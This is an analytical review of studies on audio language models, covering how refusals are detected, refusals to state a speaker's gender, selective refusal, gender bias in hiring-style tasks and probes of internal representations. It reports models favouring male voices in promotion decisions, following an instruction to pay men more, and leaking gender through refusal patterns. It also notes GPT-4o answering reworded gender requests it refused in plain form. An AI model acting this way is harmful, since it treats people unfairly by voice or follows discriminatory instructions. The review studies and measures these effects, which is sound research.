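Before applying any of the rules, researchers have to identify which replies are refusals. Lin and colleagues tried two methods on GPT-4o's replies. They searched for words such as "sorry" and "apologize", and they asked a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, whether each reply was a refusal.

Each method failed on some tasks. For speech recognition and language understanding, the two methods gave very different refusal rates, and manual inspection showed that the judge model was wrong. On two singing tasks the judge was more accurate, because GPT-4o sometimes wrote out the lyrics instead of apologising. When the task was to repeat a sentence with a different emotion, the judge wrongly reported many refusals, because GPT-4o answered with a recording and the judge could read only text. On gender classification, the researchers report that GPT-4o refused almost every time.

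An apology can also have nothing to do with policy. When *HalluAudio* asked about a woman who wasn't in the recording, four of the six models' replies began with "I'm sorry". GPT-4o Audio's reply was that it couldn't help identify specific speakers, which sounds like a policy. Phi-4's was that nobody had provided the audio, Gemini 2.5 Flash's was a request for the recording, and Qwen2-Audio's gave no reason. A keyword search for "sorry" would count all four as refusals and miss the other two replies, which came from Llama-based models and requested more context without apologising.

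Researchers need to distinguish refusals from requests for the recording and vague descriptions when they want to know whether a model has a privacy safeguard. The distinction doesn't affect the net score, which depends only on how many clips the model gets right and wrong. Scoring software needs to detect when a reply names a gender, but it can treat the other three kinds of reply alike.

Even then, mistakes can distort the scores considerably when most replies contain no answer. Suppose the scoring software in the 1,000-clip example counts 60 of the 600 refusals as wrong answers. The model then appears to have answered 460 clips, 380 of them correctly. Its accuracy when answering falls from 95% to 83%, and the adjusted figure falls from 90 to 65. The net score falls less, from 36 to 30.

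A search for gender words can count a refusal as an answer. Liu and colleagues' rule drops refusals that mention both genders, but it would count "I can't confirm that the speaker is female" as an answer.

### When the model chooses which clips to refuse

Accuracy on the clips a model answers measures its ability fairly only if those clips are typical of the whole test. If the model refuses the difficult clips, this accuracy will overstate its ability.

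Suppose the 400 answered clips in the example have easily recognisable voices and the 600 refused clips have ambiguous ones, of which the model would get only 60% right. An equally able model that answered every clip would get 380 + 360 = 740 right, or 74%, while this one scores 95% on the clips it answers.

Researchers who study classifiers that can abstain handle this problem by plotting accuracy against coverage, the share of inputs the classifier answers. The classifier gives a confidence level for each answer, and the researchers discard the least confident answers first. The table applies this method to a listener whose accuracy is 80% when it answers every clip. It assumes, as in signal detection theory, that the readings for men and women form two equal bell curves, and that the listener refuses the clips closest to the cut-off between them.

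| Coverage | Accuracy when answering | Adjusted accuracy when answering | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 80% | 60 | 60 |
| 70% | 88% | 76 | 53 |
| 40% | 94% | 88 | 35 |
| 10% | 98.5% | 97 | 10 |

The listener hears equally well in every row. As it refuses more clips, its accuracy on the clips it answers rises and its net score falls, so neither number alone measures how well it hears. At 40% coverage, the listener does almost as well as the model in the worked example. That model's 95% accuracy could come from ordinary ability and careful selection of which clips to answer.

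The table also shows why GPT-4o's perfect record on the roughly one-tenth of speaker-comparison questions it answered calls for caution. The record is unsurprising if GPT-4o answered only the easiest questions, but much more impressive if a privacy policy made it refuse regardless of difficulty.

Lin and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o refuses some tasks partly because they are difficult. It usually identified the pitch of an instrument when given a list of options, but refused to write out a sequence of pitches for a song, which is a harder version of the same task. Neither request raises an obvious safety concern. This evidence is only suggestive for questions about gender, which OpenAI's policy gives GPT-4o a separate reason to refuse.

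When a model refuses some clips, researchers can measure its accuracy at only one level of coverage, the share of clips it answers. To compare it more fairly with a model that answers every clip, they could discard the second model's least confident answers until both have the same coverage. This would still favour whichever model is better at choosing which clips to answer.

Refusals may also depend on the speaker's gender. Suppose the model in the worked example either answers "female" or refuses. It answers "female" for 380 of the 500 women and 20 of the 500 men. The totals are the same as before, with 380 right, 20 wrong and 600 refused, and its accuracy when answering is still 95%. But among the clips it answers, it is right about every woman and wrong about every man, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, or 0 after correcting for chance.

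The model refuses for 24% of women and 96% of men, so its refusals reveal the speaker's gender. Someone who treated every refusal as "male" and every answer as "female" would be right about 380 women and 480 men, or 86% of all speakers. A privacy benchmark that counted these refusals as successful protection would not detect this leak.

Comparing refusal rates for women and men would show whether a model refuses more often for one gender. Wang and colleagues publish one refusal rate per model for the gender question, without splitting it by the speaker's gender. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o's refusals varied with the user's voice and found no variation overall, but that test didn't focus on questions about gender.

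## Does a refusal show that the model cannot detect or does not use gender?

A model's refusal to state a speaker's gender doesn't show that it can't tell men's voices from women's, or that it treats them alike. A model that refuses can still have the information, as GPT-4o showed when it refused plain requests but answered reworded ones correctly. And a model that identifies speakers' gender poorly, or not at all, may still react to something in the voice, such as its pitch, when it does another task.

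The best evidence therefore comes from tests that give the model some other task and compare what it does with men's and women's voices.

### When gender comes up in another task

In *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether two recordings came from the same person. They counted how often the replies called a speaker male or female, and how often that gender matched the label. The recordings come from VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity interviews in which 55% of the speakers are men.

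The last two columns of the table give the equal error rate, the error rate at the confidence threshold where a model wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects pairs equally often. Guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Replies that mention gender | Correct when mentioned | Error rate, mixed pairs | Error rate, same-gender pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o Audio | 99.4% | 97.3% | 21.9% | 38.9% |
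| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.8% | 98.0% | 34.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.8% | 92.2% | 45.6% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.9% | 91.4% | 37.1% | 47.6% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 55.7% | 77.3% | 31.0% | 31.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | 0% | none given | 43.0% | 43.9% |

GPT-4o Audio refused most direct questions about gender in the HearSay benchmark, but here it mentioned gender in nearly every reply and was almost always right. The researchers call these mentions "unprompted", which is misleading because their prompt told the models to describe each speaker and listed gender among the traits to consider. The result shows that whether the model refuses depends on how the request brings up gender, but not that the model volunteers a speaker's gender.

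Kimi-Audio never mentioned gender here, but it correctly identified the speaker's gender on 95% of clips in HearSay, so the omission does not show that it cannot detect gender.

GPT-4o Audio also seems to have used gender to tell speakers apart. Its error rate rose from 22% to 39% when both speakers in every pair had the same gender, as one would expect if it had been relying on gender alone for many pairs. Same-gender pairs may also be harder for other reasons, such as more similar accents. Using gender is legitimate in this task, since a male and a female voice rarely belong to the same person. Testing whether a model treats people unfairly requires a task in which gender should make no difference.

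### Choosing between stereotyped words

Holtermann and colleagues played each of their 1,370 clips to a model and asked which of two terms best described the speaker. They used 12 pairs of adjectives, such as "logical" and "emotional", and 12 pairs of jobs in the same field, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant". For the job pairs, they chose the occupations with the lowest and highest shares of women in US labour statistics. The prompts never mentioned gender, and GPT-4o Audio answered them even though it refused to classify the speaker as a man or a woman.

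The researchers summarised the choices with a log odds ratio. Let M₁ and M₂ be the numbers of times the model gave men's voices the male-typed and the female-typed term, and let W₁ and W₂ be the same two counts for women's voices. Then

log odds ratio = ln[(M₁ × W₂)/(M₂ × W₁)]

Suppose the model makes 100 choices for each gender and picks the male-typed term for men 58 times and the female-typed term for women 58 times. The odds ratio is (58 × 58)/(42 × 42), or 1.91, and its logarithm is 0.65. If the model picks the male-typed term equally often for both genders, the logarithm is 0, even if it picks that term 90% of the time.

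The next table gives the published log odds ratios, with the plain odds ratios in brackets. A positive log odds ratio means the choices follow the stereotypes.

| Model | Professions | Adjectives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Pro | 0.629 (1.88) | 0.341 (1.41) |
| Gemini Flash | 0.371 (1.45) | 0.159 (1.17) |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.315 (1.37) | 0.214 (1.24) |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.090 (1.09) | 0.054 (1.06) |
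| MERaLiON-1 | 0.079 (1.08) | 0.080 (1.08) |
| MERaLiON-2 | 0.037 (1.04) | 0.007 (1.01) |
| Voxtral | 0.029 (1.03) | −0.040 (0.96) |
| Llama-Omni | 0.017 (1.02) | −0.010 (0.99) |

If each model picks male-typed and female-typed jobs equally often overall, Gemini Pro's score for professions means that it gives the male-typed job to about 58% of men and 42% of women. GPT-4o Audio would give it to about 51% of men and 49% of women. So GPT-4o Audio, the model that refuses, appears to treat the voices differently, but only slightly.

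GPT-4o Audio's scores are statistically significant by the published test for both professions (z = 5.0) and adjectives (z = 3.1). But the test treats the 36 choices about each clip as independent. If choices about the same clip had a correlation of roughly 0.15, the true standard error for professions would be about 2.5 times the published one, and the result would no longer be significant. For adjectives, a correlation of 0.04 would be enough. The evidence that GPT-4o Audio's choices follow the speaker's gender is therefore much weaker than the published p-values suggest.

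The scores may also understate how much the voice matters, because the formula pools all 12 pairs, and pooling shrinks the odds ratio when a model strongly prefers one term in each pair. Suppose a model calls 95% of men and 90% of women "accountant" rather than "event planner", but only 10% of men and 5% of women "courier" rather than "secretary". The odds ratio is 2.1 within each pair. When the pairs are pooled, the model gives the male-typed job to 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women, and the odds ratio falls to 1.2. A model can therefore get a low pooled score even though the voice affects its answers, if it usually picks the same job in a pair for both men and women. Scores for each pair would show whether this happened with GPT-4o Audio.

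Differences can be much larger when a model hears two speakers together. In another task, models heard a man and a woman say the same words and wrote a profile of each. Gemini Pro's odds of using "analytical" were 10.8 times higher for the men, and its odds of using "collaborative" were 5.4 times higher for the women. The models then assigned the two speakers to contrasting roles, such as leading a workshop on professional life or one on home life. Gemini Flash made the stereotyped assignment about 77% of the time in these career scenarios. Asking a model to contrast two people probably exaggerates what it would do with one caller, but hiring and casting decisions often involve comparing people.

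### Pitch affects choices even in models that name gender badly

GPT-4o Audio's choices differ more when the clips are sorted by pitch than when they are sorted by gender. It chose the female-typed profession 45.0% of the time for the lowest-pitched eighth of voices, between 84 and 104 Hz, and 51.5% for the highest-pitched eighth, above 208 Hz. For Gemini Pro, the shares were 49.9% and 68.2%.

All eight models leaned further towards female-typed professions for the highest voices, including Voxtral (from 61.1% to 65.2%) and Llama-Omni (from 52.6% to 56.1%), which had done little better or worse than guessing when asked for the speaker's gender. If these differences are real, a model can fail to identify gender when asked directly and still treat high and low voices differently.

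However, the researchers matched the clips by gender, not by pitch, so the highest- and lowest-pitched groups may also differ in what the speakers say, in accent, or in how many voices are synthetic. Their experiment on stereotyped adjectives avoids this problem by lowering the pitch of the highest voices while keeping the words the same. In the unaltered recordings, GPT-4o Audio chose female-typed adjectives 7.5 points more often for the highest group than for the lowest. After the researchers lowered the pitch, it chose them 1.2 points less often for the highest group than for the lowest, a difference that isn't significant.

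That near-match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers picked the step where the two groups matched best for each model. The gradual fall from step to step is better evidence that the sound influences the choice.

### GPT-4o Audio's stereotypes are stronger with names

To compare voice with text, Holtermann and colleagues gave four models the words of each clip in writing, attributed to someone with a typically male or female first name. The table shows the log odds ratios for professions:

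| Model | From voice | From names in text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Pro | 0.629 | 0.233 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.371 | 0.154 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.315 | 0.062 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.090 | 0.399 |

For GPT-4o Audio, a name had more than four times the effect of a voice, and its bias from names was the largest of the four models. The model clearly associates jobs with gender, so its small score on voices doesn't mean it is free of stereotypes. Its post-training may discourage it from drawing conclusions about people from their voices but not from their names, or it may use first names more readily than sound. The set-up also differed in one respect, because GPT-4o Audio requires an audio file and the researchers gave it a silent one with the text.

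The paper concludes that voice generally amplifies bias beyond text. This holds for three of the four models, but GPT-4o Audio shows less bias with voice than with text for professions. The paper reports average increases of 0.14 for adjectives and 0.11 for professions, but the published scores for these four models give 0.11 for adjectives and 0.14 for professions.

### A promotion decision

The promotion test by He and colleagues is the closest to a direct test of whether a model that refuses to identify gender treats male and female voices alike. It used synthetic voices from the same Google service as the voices in their gender questions, which GPT-4o refused to answer. Every voice made the same claim to be a great construction worker, and GPT-4o recommended promoting 13 of the 20 male voices (65%) and 8 of the 23 female voices (34.8%).

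The gap is 30 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35/20 + 0.348 × 0.652/23), or 14.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 59 points. This approximation is unreliable with so few voices. Fisher's exact test avoids it by calculating the probability of a result at least this unlikely if the 21 recommendations were assigned at random among the 43 voices, which is about 7%. The data suggest that GPT-4o favoured the male voices, but chance could also explain the gap, and the size of any true gap is very uncertain.

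The researchers tried other scenarios with the same number of voices:

| Scenario | Male voices | Female voices | Gap | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promote the construction worker | 65% | 34.8% | 30 points | 2 to 59 |
| Promote the make-up salesperson | 45% | 26% | 19 points | −9 to 47 |
| Advise carpentry over housekeeping | 75% | 69.6% | 5 points | −21 to 32 |
| Judge a presentation "confident" | 100% | 100% | 0 points | not informative |

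With four scenarios, the chance that at least one would show a striking gap by luck is higher than 7%. The small gaps also don't prove that the model treated the voices equally. The interval for carpentry includes gaps as large as the one for the construction worker. And because the model called every speaker confident, that scenario could have revealed only an extreme difference.

In another scenario, the prompt told the model to offer men higher salaries than women. The researchers present this as an example of strong bias, but it shows that the model followed a discriminatory instruction, which is a separate problem from bias the model shows without being instructed to.

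In the make-up scenario, the job is stereotypically female, yet more of the men got the promotion. If that gap is real, GPT-4o favours men's voices in general rather than matching people to stereotyped jobs. A forced choice between two job titles can't detect such a general preference, so the test by Holtermann and colleagues could miss it.

Adding more voices would help more than adding more sentences. Synthetic voices differ in clarity, accent and liveliness as well as gender, so with only about 20 voices of each gender, a few unusually appealing male voices could create the gap. A stronger test would have several hundred speakers read the same sentence and check whether the gap remains between voices of similar quality.

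### Does better detection cause more bias?

Holtermann and colleagues argue that as models learn to infer gender from voices, they also begin to discriminate. Of the seven models they scored on gender detection, those above their 80% threshold had clearly larger log odds ratios than those below it.

Part of this pattern is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a model recognises a speaker's gender correctly with probability a. It picks the male-typed term with probability s for speakers it takes to be men and t for those it takes to be women. Men then get the male-typed term with probability as + (1 − a)t, and women with probability (1 − a)s + at. Subtracting one from the other gives

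difference between men and women = (2a − 1)(s − t)

A model's gender bias depends on its chance-adjusted detection score and on how strongly it stereotypes the people it has classified. A model that doesn't detect gender will show no bias by gender, however strong its stereotypes are. Good detection therefore makes this kind of bias possible but doesn't necessarily produce it.

Under the formula, Gemini Pro's difference of about 16 points for professions, divided by its adjusted detection score of 0.98, implies that it stereotypes by about 16 points when it recognises the speaker's gender. Voxtral's difference is only 0.7 points, but its adjusted detection score is 0.07, which implies 10 points, with an interval from about −3 to 23. Voxtral may therefore stereotype as strongly as Gemini Pro when it recognises the speaker's gender. The calculation assumes that Voxtral's spoken answers reflect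 everything it detects, and the pitch results give some reason to doubt this.

General capability could also explain the pattern. The researchers note that bias was most pronounced in larger, typically more capable models. Such models may be better at detecting gender and more likely to use any cue when they have to choose between two terms, or they may have learned stronger stereotypes from more data. Seven models are too few to separate these explanations statistically, and they aren't independent, because two are Gemini models and two are MERaLiON models.

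*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) offers a check with other models and less restrictive tasks. Twelve models responded to recordings of 91 actors who all speak the same 12 sentences. The models wrote a story, suggested hobbies, reviewed a job candidate, cast an actor or profiled a shopper. A language model then extracted details such as occupation from each reply.

The study's bias score for gender is the percentage of answers that would have to change for the results for men and women to match. DeSTA, an open model, scored 46 on hobbies, which means that the answers for the two groups overlap by 54%, although the paper says that such groups barely overlap. To test significance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the gender labels by speaker rather than by clip, which avoids treating many clips of one actor as independent evidence. Every model showed significant gender differences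 on at least four of the five tasks.

Five of the models, or close relatives of them, also appear in HearSay, where Wang and colleagues measured detection. The right-hand column averages the five published bias scores:

| Model | Detection in HearSay | Average bias in *VIBE* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-Audio | 95.3% | 17.0 |
| Step-Audio 2 | 94.6% | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 93.9% | 2.7 |
| Phi-4 | 79.1% | 7.7 |
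| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 71.5% | 10.9 |

Qwen2.5-Omni detects gender well and shows the least bias, while Flash-Lite is the weakest detector of the five and has the second-highest bias score. The rank correlation between detection and bias is only 0.3, which means little with five models. The two studies used different recordings, so this isn't a clean test, but it counts against the idea that good detection brings strong bias. Lin, Hirota and colleagues also point out that a model can look fair because it gives everyone nearly the same answer.

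Other work is mixed. *Speak Your Mind* (2025) tested four models that continue a spoken recording, and found consistent gender effects only in the one that could reproduce speakers' voices reasonably well. This is consistent with a link between capability and gender effects, but the evidence comes from a single model. *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* found a preference for male-oriented answers that persisted after the researchers made the voices gender-neutral. That preference can't depend on detecting each speaker's gender. It is a default that applies to every speaker, so a log odds ratio would not capture it.

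### What the missing model could change

The study by Holtermann and colleagues gives no detection score for GPT-4o Audio, but the model's 97% accuracy in the speaker comparison task suggests that it detects gender well. Its bias would be unusually small compared with that of other good detectors.

If the good detectors are the three models with the largest log odds ratios (Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Qwen2-Audio), their average bias for professions is 0.44, compared with 0.04 for the other four. Adding GPT-4o Audio to the good detectors would lower their average to 0.35, still above the other group's. GPT-4o Audio would still rank fourth of eight for bias in professions, but on adjectives it would rank below MERaLiON-1, so the two groups would overlap.

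Including GPT-4o Audio would therefore leave the correlation mostly intact but weaken the claim about its cause. The model would be one that detects gender well but uses it only a little, at least when choosing job titles. If OpenAI's post-training is the reason, developers can reduce this bias without removing models' ability to detect gender. Comparing the model before and after post-training would test whether it is the reason, but only OpenAI can do that.

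### Reading the model's internal vectors

Outside researchers can train probes on any model whose weights are public. Because probes don't depend on the model's answers, they could in principle distinguish a model that can't detect gender from one that detects it but refuses to state it.

Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, applied this method to Google's Gemma 4 12B, which has no separate audio encoder. They averaged the model's vectors over each of 4,620 recordings of people reading sentences, and trained a probe at every layer to predict the speaker's labeled sex. No speaker appeared in both the training and the test data. The best probe had a macro-F1 of 0.998, compared with 0.41 for always naming the more common sex. They also trained probes on shuffled labels to check that the method doesn't find patterns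 where none exist.

Most other information about the speaker faded in later layers. A probe identified individual speakers with 99.7% accuracy at layer 6, but hardly better than chance at layer 48, the last layer. The paper reports that gender was still readable at layer 48, with a score of 0.998, although its summary of results puts the gender score within 5% of its peak only as far as layer 33.

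When Farhadipour and colleagues asked Gemma 4 12B for speakers' gender in parliamentary recordings, it was right only 60.7% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the probe result from Rahul and colleagues, because the recordings and set-up differ and Rahul and colleagues probed the base version without a text prompt. Still, such a large gap suggests that poor answers don't necessarily mean the information is absent.

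A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* describes an experiment that added a fixed vector to a speech recogniser's internal state to make male voices look female. At the next layer, the share of these clips that a probe classified as female rose from 8% to 99.9%, but the recogniser's word error rate rose only from 36.76% to 36.88%. Recognising words may not depend much on the speaker's gender, so the same change might matter more in a model that is choosing job titles. Still, the experiment shows that researchers have to check the model's output as well as the probe.

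Interventions on audio language models can show more. Banerjee and colleagues investigated why Qwen2-Audio follows false written claims about a speaker. They estimated that the text influenced the answer about 18 times as much as the audio. When they stopped the model from drawing on the false claim in its middle layers while it wrote a free-form reply, the share of replies that followed the text fell from 100% to 38%.

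In multiple-choice questions, blocking the direct link between the claim and the answer made no difference, because the claim had already spread to other parts of the prompt. An intervention that changes nothing may therefore have targeted the wrong route, so it doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information.

These methods can't yet show whether the models that refuse most detect or use gender, because GPT-4o's weights are closed and the open models in HearSay hardly ever refuse to state gender. Researchers could train an open model to refuse and probe it before and after the training. If the probe predicts gender equally well both times, the training changed what the model says and not what it detects. They could then change the gender information inside the model while keeping the recording the same, and see whether the model's promotion decisions change.
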